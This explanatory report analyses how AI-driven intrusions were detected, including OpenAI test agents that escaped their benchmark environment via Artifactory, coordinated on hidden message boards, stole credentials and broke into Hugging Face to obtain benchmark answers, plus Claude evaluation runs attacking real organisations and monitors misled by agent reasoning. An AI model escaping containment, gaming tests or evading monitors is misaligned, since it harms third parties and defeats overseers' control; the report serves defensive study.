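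Sophos studied casework and data from a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations and concluded that AI is speeding up attacks rather than creating new types of attack, though it reports limited evidence of entirely new ones. In its main case, an operator ran about a dozen AI agents on a rogue device inside a customer's network to write malware and test it against Sophos's and CrowdStrike's products. The agents did in days what would have taken a human developer weeks, and the operator went on to steal data and deploy ransomware.

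This saved time in preparation, which the race condition leaves out because it measures time only from first access. Faster preparation can still hurt the defender indirectly, because new malware takes longer to detect if it arrives before anyone has written a signature for it.

Sophos's own red team (staff who attack a system to test it) ran an AI agent called OpenClaw on an internal network. Mapping the company's accounts and machines took three hours instead of three days. The team spent longer building safety limits for the agent than running the test, a step that a criminal might skip.

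Sophos also warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace in the victim's records, so the number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can prove. The averages above may include some AI-run intrusions that nobody recognised as such.

### Sixty-nine minutes on 10 May 2026

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) gives a timed record of an intrusion that Michael Clark attributes to an AI agent. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. The intruder entered through a server running marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser. The server was reachable from the internet and had a known flaw that its owner had not fixed.

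The intruder connected at 18:23:44 UTC and began searching for credentials thirty seconds later. It found keys to a cloud account and left after about fifteen minutes. After 48 minutes with no visible activity, it used one of the stolen keys at 19:26 to enter the cloud account, where it fetched a login key for a second server, a gateway to the internal network. It logged in to the gateway at 19:30:30 and found a database password there. By 19:32:23 it had issued the last of the commands that copied the database.

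Clark says the whole intrusion took under an hour, but his timetable spans almost 69 minutes. He also says the pause before the first cloud request lasted four minutes, which doesn't match the timetable either. He suggests the pause came from moving the stolen keys between two sets of tools. Excluding the long gap, the visible activity adds up to about 21 minutes.

The intruder took 67 minutes to reach the gateway, a breakout time more than twice CrowdStrike's average for criminals. But it took only 113 seconds to complete the last stage, in which it ran eight sessions on the gateway and copied a database.

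Clark's evidence for an agent comes mainly from those 113 seconds. He argues that somebody, or something, was composing the commands during the session, and points to four signs:

- The intruder requested six database tables by name, although nothing on the gateway identified the application that used the database.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands while the sessions were arriving from six different addresses.
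- The commands separated and shortened their output in ways that help a program read it.
- The intruder took values such as the database password from the result of one step and used them in the next.

None of these is decisive. The intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds before requesting the first one, so the table names may have come from that list. People also leave comments in scripts. Clark accepts that a well-written script could show any one of the formatting habits, and that a script with enough extra logic could reuse its own output.

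Together, the signs make an agent the most likely explanation for the gateway stage, but Clark's "clear-cut" is too strong. All his evidence comes from the victim's side, and he has no records from the model's developer, which could settle the matter. He also has little evidence about the entry or the 48-minute silence, and a person could have been involved in either. Clark describes a second case through the same notebook software, on 29 May, in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (2026).

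Clark also does not identify the owner of the systems or mention any alert or response, so the case shows how quickly an intruder can move but not how a company's defences would perform. Twelve requests for stored secrets came from eleven addresses within 22 seconds. This would complicate detection, because a rule that counts suspicious requests per address would have counted only one or two from each.

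### Three defenders and two intrusions

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network at ten on a Friday night and sets off the first alert ten minutes later. It might need an hour to reach its goal, a little less than on 10 May, or thirteen hours, about as long as the escalation at Hugging Face in July 2026.

The first defender has software that cuts off the intruder one minute after the alert. The second has a night shift. The alert waits in a queue for 30 minutes, an analyst investigates for 20 minutes, and getting approval and cutting off access takes another 15. The third follows the same procedures, but nobody looks at alerts until nine on Monday morning. These response times are invented to show where each defender loses time.

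| Defender | Detect | Triage | Contain | Total | One-hour intrusion | Thirteen-hour intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic containment | 10 min | none | 1 min | 11 min | Stopped with 49 min left | Stopped with 12 h 49 min left |
| Night shift | 10 min | 50 min | 15 min | 1 h 15 min | 15 min too late | Stopped with 11 h 45 min left |
| Monday review | 10 min | 59 h 10 min | 15 min | 59 h 35 min | 58 h 35 min too late | 46 h 35 min too late |

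The night shift narrowly fails to stop the one-hour intrusion. It would finish in 55 minutes if the alert waited ten minutes in the queue instead of thirty. Faster analysts could not plausibly help the company that waits until Monday, where even an intruder working at a slow human pace would succeed.

All three results depend on the early alert. If the thirteen-hour intruder did nothing suspicious for the first twelve hours, a team working at the night shift's pace would finish five minutes too late. Automatic containment would still succeed if the software recognised the activity and cut off the right thing.

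On 10 May the right way to contain the intruder changed during the intrusion. Isolating the notebook server would have worked for the first fifteen minutes at most. After that the intruder had the cloud keys and no longer needed the server, so a defender would have had to revoke the keys. If an alert had fired thirty seconds in, when the search for credentials began, and the night shift had immediately understood what was stolen, it would have revoked the keys after about 65 minutes at the pace in the table. The intruder had used them to fetch the gateway's login key about two minutes earlier. A defender whose first alert came from the gateway would have had less than two minutes for the whole response.

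### Speed, parallelism and persistence

People who discuss "machine speed" often fail to distinguish three advantages that an agent may have: acting quickly, working on many targets at once, and keeping going for days.

Speed is the least new of these. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 took 27 seconds, and the criminals who attacked the law firm found a way around a firewall in ten seconds. A script can also copy a database in two minutes if its author knows the system in advance. Clark argues that the agent's contribution is doing this on an unfamiliar system without preparation, which he says changes the cost of an attack but not attackers' capability. Automatic containment gives defenders at least a partial answer to speed.

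The agents at Hugging Face averaged about three actions a minute over roughly four days. A person can work at that rate for an hour or two, but not through four nights. Blocking a single step also delays an agent less than it delays a script, because the agent can try another way. But a long intrusion gives the defender more alerts and more chances to act on one. An agent's persistence therefore mainly hurts companies that leave alerts unread overnight or at weekends, and human spies already take advantage of those gaps.

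Simultaneous intrusions can overload triage, the step that depends most on people, even if the agents are no faster than in the earlier example and the analysts work just as well. Suppose a security contractor has two analysts on duty and no cases waiting, and each case takes an analyst 35 minutes to investigate and contain. If agents break into ten of the contractor's customers at the same moment, and each break-in sets off an alert after ten minutes, the analysts finish the first two cases 45 minutes after the break-ins and the last two after 185 minutes. If each intrusion takes an hour, the analysts stop only two of the ten in time.

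Parallelism is probably the greatest of the three strains on companies that rely on people to triage alerts. So far it shows up more in single campaigns, such as the one against about thirty organisations in 2025, than in the overall volume of attacks. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the intrusion activity CrowdStrike tracks rose by only about 4% in the year to June 2026, even though the company counted automated attacks for the first time. It had risen 27% the year before. CrowdStrike attributes the slowdown to attackers putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns.

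The queue is also growing because of widespread AI adoption among customers, according to CrowdStrike (2026). In August, the company reported that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does.

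## What was noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Nobody had told them to. Security software at both companies detected them. At Hugging Face, the warning did not reach the on-call team in time, and the agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend. At OpenAI, staff had investigated two alerts in the weeks before the break-in. They let the tests continue after the first and resumed them two days after the second.

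### From a test to another company's servers

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks models to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* traces the benchmark to a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The company had switched off the safeguards that normally restrain its models to measure their full hacking ability. Two models took part, and an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents stopped trying to solve them and went looking for the answers. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from those 198.

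The test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could request software packages from JFrog's Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Agents reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory that JFrog did not know about. There they found passwords and access tokens that Hugging Face users had leaked, including 14 working tokens in a single public dataset. They uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, which let them obtain the credentials of a Hugging Face server and later run commands on it. From there they spread through several clusters, groups of servers that a company manages as one system.

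InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated their work. It draws on six days of research at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left notes for one another in Artifactory, which became a message board for requests, tools and stolen credentials. OpenAI's staff came across the message board more than once before July.

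### A weekend at Hugging Face

On 27 July, Hugging Face published its own technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). A summary by noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives the number of actions on each day.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a control channel |
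| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's servers and spreading through its clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Investigators later recovered 17,613 actions that the agents took in about four and a half days, which matches the count in Hugging Face's interactive replay of the attack. Hugging Face could not have seen all of them at the time. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it rebuilt the actions from the agents' own logs on an outside code-testing server, then matched them with records from its own platform. The agents had taken over that server, which belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, and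 used it as their base. The 4,914 actions on Thursday and Friday came before any Hugging Face server had disclosed a credential.

The agents spent about two and a half days inside. By OpenAI's timetable, the first server exposed its credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, and the last recorded action came 57 hours and 36 minutes later, at 14:14 on Monday. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, a dataset-processing worker, at 16:07 on Saturday. According to noze, they had full control of one machine at 19:53, and at 22:43 they used a single stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters. OpenAI puts that last step closer to midnight.

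Hugging Face's software detected the attack. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a system in which a language model sorts through security records to separate real signals from everyday noise. The disclosure says that correlating those signals flagged the compromise.

Writers who summarised the later timeline disagree about what went wrong. Hatagale writes that the software combined signals from running programs and from the SIEM into a coherent picture of an attack, but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. noze writes that the signals were never correlated while the attack was running. Hugging Face mainly needed software that could connect the signals if noze is right, or a better rule for when to page the on-call team if Hatagale is.

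Hugging Face's statements favour Hatagale's view that the software connected the signals. The company credited correlation with the discovery and announced that a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week". It would be odd to single out this improvement if the software had not done so. Hatagale and noze agree that the software rated the alert's severity too low. noze may be describing the practical result, since people get no picture of the attack from a correlated alert they don't read.

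Neither of them gives a time for the alert. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", and that the agents had moved through its clusters "over a weekend". This suggests that people recognised the attack on Monday 13 July. The last recorded action came that afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access, so containment probably took hours once somebody attempted it. Most of the delay would then have been between the software's alert and the staff recognising the attack, as it was at the US federal agency in 2024.

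Paging staff earlier could have changed the outcome. The night shift in the earlier example needed 65 minutes from an alert to cut off an intruder. If such a team had received a clear alert at 16:07 on Saturday, it would have finished at 17:12, more than two and a half hours before the agents fully controlled any machine. Even an alert at 21:00 would have left enough time to stop the agents from becoming administrators of several clusters. The team would have had to revoke credentials as well as isolate a server, because the agents had posted credentials from Hugging Face's servers on their message board at 05:04 that morning.

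By Monday the agents already had the benchmark solutions they came for. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces the company's list of the customer content they reached: five datasets containing solutions to ExploitGym and to CyberGym, a related benchmark. A 731-megabyte file of CyberGym material arrived in OpenAI's test environment at 17:28 on Sunday, almost 21 hours before the last recorded action. The agents had also run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

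The two companies' accounts of the damage do not fully match. noze reports that Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI wrote a month later that on 13 July its agents had modified a private repository, proposed a code change and triggered an automated run, and that the branch they used was later deleted without reaching any product. Both statements could be true if the review covered only what remained in the repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly notes that the failure to find bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data was taken.

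### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed. Its monitoring tools then raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. All three came on weekends, but OpenAI had people available to investigate each time.

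#### 27 June: a port sweep

On the evening of Friday 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services respond.

Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and understood that the agents were using Artifactory both to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

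OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. They had found the true source of the alert, but may have thought it harmless because scanning a network looks normal during a test of hacking ability. They seem to have missed the administrator accounts, which were less than two days old. OpenAI mentions the discovery of such accounts only in its description of the next alert. The agents kept their access for another eight days, and on 29 June they began running their own code inside Artifactory.

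#### 5 July: an outage

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and while restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and repositories, as well as plug-ins that could run commands. They correctly concluded that somebody had gained administrator access to Artifactory. The crash seems to have done more than any security sensor to expose the intrusion.

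OpenAI took Artifactory offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. It no longer gave every new test the same credential, and it blocked the flaw the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

This repaired the compromised server competently, but it left the agents free to look for another way out. OpenAI admits that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response at the time. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The people deciding whether to resume the tests apparently lacked this information.

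At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory. They had a new message board that afternoon and were inside Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, so it apparently received no warning at any point during the intrusion into Hugging Face. Some of its controls did work in that period. On 9 July, for example, its network rules blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them through Artifactory. An alert about a blocked connection from a hacking test could have been a useful warning.

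OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be right, but OpenAI concluded this after studying the incident, and it does not say how many false positives the system raises in ordinary use. Hugging Face, as the victim, could not have used such a system.

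#### 19 July: unusual identity calls

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests from accounts connected to Artifactory. This time the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

In those hours, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets (14:43), exploited a publicly known operating system flaw to gain full control of the machine running Artifactory (15:59), and created a new administrator account (16:48). At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began stopping the runs, an agent completed one of the tasks OpenAI had set.

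Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the 956 secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's own monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden might have tried to switch the sensors off.

A team as fast as the night shift would have acted at 13:08, well before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI does not say how long its responders each spent waiting, investigating and deciding, so it is hard to tell which step was slow.

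On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials. Nobody had noticed the theft by 19 July, when agents in a separate test run, using a different model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory. They used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting accounts would not have kept them out for long, because they could create new credentials at any time.

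In the early hours of Monday, responders shut down six workloads that agents had started, disabled 311 message-board repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. Judging by the number of accounts, the agents had done a lot without setting off an alert.

### How the two investigations met

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

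On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI does not name. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

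Hugging Face's investigators had also found two other details that matched, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the account at the outside storage service. Matching credentials alone would have left some doubt, because two unrelated intruders can steal or buy the same password. They are much less likely to also share a storage account and leave traces of the same company's internal server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

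The discovery depended partly on luck. OpenAI writes that the attack on its own infrastructure played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and that on 19 July it had no sign of a connection. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have had no reason to open the files. Hugging Face might still have traced the hostname to OpenAI. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had already found the hostname by 17 July, when the two companies were first in contact. If it had, sharing what they knew then could have revealed the connection before the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems two days later.

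### What caused the delays

| Interval | Length | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: first command on a server to last recorded action | 46 h 7 min | The alert's severity was too low to page anyone |
| OpenAI: port-sweep alert to taking Artifactory offline | About 8 days | Staff judged that the run could continue |
| OpenAI: rebuilding Artifactory to renewed internet access | 46 h 50 min | Containment closed one route and left the agents able to look for others |
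| OpenAI: renewed internet access to the next reported alert | About 11½ days | Sensors, or the rules applied to their records, missed the activity |
| OpenAI: identity alert to stopping the first runs | 5 h 34 min | Triage and containment were too slow |

The sensors clearly failed in only one of these intervals, though it was the longest and most damaging. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July were accurate, and on 27 June the responders knew how the agents were communicating. They seem to have underestimated what the agents might do next, which faster software would not have prevented.

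OpenAI also had a correlation problem, because what some staff knew did not reach others. One team had seen the message board in May, responders identified it in June, and the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. A SIEM cannot correlate a log entry with something a colleague noticed six weeks earlier and never recorded as a security event.

In the extracts on skybrian-links, Hugging Face draws a different lesson, that volume changes the defender's problem because thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Hatagale's figures partly support this, since only 56 of the actions, about 0.3%, copied data out. The agents had also scrambled much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. These obstacles made the investigation harder, but they are a less convincing explanation for the missed weekend,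 because Hugging Face's software apparently did detect the attack despite the volume.

### Ordinary weaknesses

The agents found some previously unknown flaws, but they made most of their progress inside Hugging Face by exploiting common configuration mistakes. Hugging Face concludes that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same weaknesses.

The most damaging mistake was in how Hugging Face set up a program that connects people to its clusters. The program used the same credential for every cluster, and a setup error had attached that credential to a group with unrestricted administrator rights, so anyone who stole it could control several clusters. noze names two other secrets that the agents should not have been able to reach: a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue valid credentials of their own, and a key for the company's private network.

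Other settings made it easier to reach that credential. Programs that processed strangers' datasets could request the credentials of the machine they ran on from the cloud provider. A storage program had permission to start new workloads anywhere in its cluster, and no rule rejected workloads that requested full access to the underlying machine. Hatagale remarks that people rarely decide to let programs get their machine's credentials, which is allowed by default.

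At OpenAI, many test workloads used the same Artifactory credential. The agents built their first message board without exploiting a software flaw, because that credential let them write files that other agents could read. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regards this as a classic failure of isolation, since the supposedly separate agents could all reach one shared service that had network access. He argues that engineers have known for decades to assume that a test environment will eventually fail and to limit the damage in advance.

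OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' ability to find unknown flaws. Both explanations have some support. Repairing the known flaw on 5 July did not stop the agents, because they found another. But a new flaw in Artifactory would have been much less useful to them if Artifactory had not been connected to the internet.

Several ordinary controls blocked some of the agents' actions. Hugging Face's web address filter rejected an early attempt to reach the cloud provider's credentials, although the agents found another way to get some. When an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, tried to list more of a cluster's contents and read its secrets, the cluster's permissions stopped it. Hatagale reports that permission rules also denied every real attempt to change Hugging Face's cloud account. These controls worked automatically, without anyone having to be on watch or recognise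 the intruder as an AI agent.

### How far one case generalises

Security specialists disagree about how much the incident should change other companies' plans. A panel on the incident held by SANS, a security training organisation, was divided, although one of its published conclusions was that nothing in the attack was new. OpenAI calls the incident a critical shift and expects criminals to use groups of agents against ordinary companies soon.

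The weaknesses probably apply most widely to other companies, because many have credentials that are too powerful, keys that never expire and internal services that too many programs can reach. The missed page is probably relevant elsewhere too, since companies that don't run AI platforms can also give an alert the wrong severity or notify the on-call team too late.

OpenAI's decision on 27 June is harder to generalize from. Most companies do not run hundreds of agents assigned to break into systems, so few analysts will have such a ready explanation for a port sweep. The closest equivalent elsewhere may be a security test, or a company's own coding agents doing something unexpected. An analyst who traces an alert to an approved program may stop without checking whether the program has gone beyond its task.

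Hugging Face was also an unusual victim. Its business requires it to process files from strangers, which gives intruders a way in that many companies do not have. But its detection system used a language model for triage, and its engineers could run an AI model on their own machines when commercial models refused much of the forensic work. A company of similar size in another industry might have noticed less and taken longer to understand what had happened.

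The agents were also unusual intruders because they were looking for test answers, and most of what they did to Hugging Face served that purpose. Hatagale notes that they tried out destructive commands in its cloud account using a mode that checks permissions without making changes. A criminal with administrator access to several clusters on a Saturday night could have encrypted the servers and demanded payment. This would have been easier to notice, but it would also have done far more harm by Monday.

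Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and each had reasons to present its own conduct favourably. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to check key findings, and METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved. In July, noze noted that no outside forensic investigation had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report supports much of Hugging Face's timeline, but OpenAI could not observe what happened to alerts inside Hugging Face, so the only evidence on why nobody was paged sooner still comes from Hugging Face.

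## Who noticed the other publicly known AI-driven intrusions?

Hugging Face's own software detected the agents that broke into its servers, although its staff learned of them late. In most other publicly known cases, an outsider found the intruder first, sometimes the company that built the AI model and sometimes a security firm that came across the attacker's files. The published accounts rarely mention an alert on the victim's side, and several leave out when the intrusion began.

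### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

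The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic writes that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but it does not give a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It does not report whether any of those organisations had already noticed the intrusions.

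A ban takes away the attackers' AI agent but leaves any access they already have to a victim's network. In one database theft, the agent created an extra user account so the attackers could return. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had passed their access to other teams for longer operations. The victims had to find and close that access themselves.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, and its main evidence is speed. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests and carried out several operations a second, which no person could do by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude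 spent two to six hours on a database theft and a human spent five to twenty minutes.

The percentage is hard to check. Anthropic did not explain how it counted, and outside researchers complained that it published no indicators of compromise. In its two examples, humans account for about 1% to 14% of the working time, so the 10–20% Anthropic assigns to them must measure something else. Neither example seems to count the work of building the attack software. The speed of the requests shows that a machine was issuing them, but conventional code may have made some of the decisions, because the attackers' software tracked each attack and decided when to move to the next phase.

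Humans also chose the targets and approved exploiting flaws, using stolen credentials and the final selection of data. They had to check the agent's results because Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. It is reasonable to conclude that agents did most of the hands-on work under human direction, but not to rely on the exact figure.

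### What happened when security products flagged the malware

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the case studies do not mention the victims' defences. One exception is the case study of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

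The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product flagged the malware, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the product no longer flagged it. Some products therefore did recognise the malware, but a company that only deleted the flagged file would soon have faced a new version. The alert was useful mainly as a reason to look for the intruder. Some of the group's malware also froze security updates on the victim's machine, so the machine would not have received new signatures.

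Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can write them. It doesn't report how long either takes, so this is a plausible inference from one group's methods. Microsoft had also noticed the group's activity. In July 2026, its threat researchers had published a report on one of the group's methods, which used hotel WiFi to deliver malware to guests.

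The same publication describes several criminals whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. At another victim, they started with one stolen developer token and had full control of the cloud environment in about three hours. The night shift in the earlier example, which needed 65 minutes after an alert, could have stopped the second intrusion if an alert had come in the first two hours. Anthropic does not report whether either victim received an alert.

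### Claude models that attacked real companies during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

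Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated to April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not detected the activity, and it was still trying to reach the third. In a list at the end of the same post, Anthropic states more broadly that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", but it reports no answer from the third, so whether that organisation noticed is unknown.

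These agents were not especially stealthy. They used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and in one run the agent scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's web application. In another test, four runs attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. According to a September assessment by Anthropic, one of these runs downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted a user's account. The agent also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

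In a third test, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials while inspecting this one, and the agent used them to enter the vendor's live database. Removing the package from PyPI did not cancel the stolen credentials.

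Anthropic does not report that any victim's staff ended a run. The agent that published the package ran out of time while preparing another one. The run that deleted the user's account ended when the company's server stopped responding, which Anthropic does not explain. In the scanning run, the agent concluded that its target was real and stopped. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed parts of that run.

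#### The fourth incident

The first review had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August while assembling material for METR's upcoming investigation, and found a fourth incident among them, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then broke into a third party's machine, found a password there and gained administrator access. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that the evaluation company Irregular built all four tests.

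The run ended only when the agent used up its computing allowance. Anthropic had notified the affected party by September, but does not report whether that party had noticed anything. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the incident, even though it had a complete record of the agent's actions. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incident of similar severity.

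Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would catch the three earlier incidents if they happened again. Its new monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, reliably caught them. A slower monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the PyPI incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because the agent's written reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A developer sees more of an agent than a victim does, but the extra information can mislead the developer's monitor.

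### Two cases that people noticed sooner

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, detected its own agents much faster. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful.

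Many companies already look for unusual outgoing data, and the institute's staff did not need to recognise an AI agent to act on it. Unlike a victim, they could stop the agents directly, because the agents were running on the institute's own systems. Even so, the activity lasted about three days.

The other case involved DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board from May 2026. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages, but the agents kept posting. Posting unwanted pages is much milder than breaking into a server, but the case shows that a victim can notice agents without being able to stop them at the source.

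### The intrusions in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into several Mexican government bodies. Check Point, a security company, reports that the campaign affected nine agencies and lasted about two months, while Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) gives a duration of roughly one month. The stolen data came to 150 gigabytes and included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

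Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, discovered the intrusions in late February. Its researchers found the attacker's conversations with Claude while looking for evidence that hackers had left exposed online. They were not acting on an alert from a victim or an AI company. By then the campaign was about two months old and may already have ended.

Claude at first resisted the attacker's request to delete logs, calling such instructions "red flags" because legitimate testers document their actions. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave it a detailed playbook, which overcame its resistance. A model's refusal could warn its developer of an attack, but Anthropic's representative said the company investigated in response to Gambit's claims. Anthropic disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

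OpenAI also banned the attacker's accounts and thanked Gambit for contacting it. It says its tools refused the attempts it identified. But Gambit's researchers found that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to move through networks and how likely detection was, so the tools probably didn't refuse every request.

It is less clear what the victims knew. Mexican officials announced in December that they were investigating breaches at public institutions, but nobody has established whether these were the same intrusions. The national electoral institute, which Gambit lists as a victim, said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. Each denial could be correct, or the institution could have missed the intruder. Gambit also had a commercial reason to seek attention, since it published its findings alongside an announcement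 of $61 million in funding.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* independently supports one part of Gambit's account. Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial systems, examined more than 350 files from an intrusion at the water utility serving Monterrey. The attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Although the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to such equipment and recognised the server's importance. Claude then tried a long list of likely passwords on the server.

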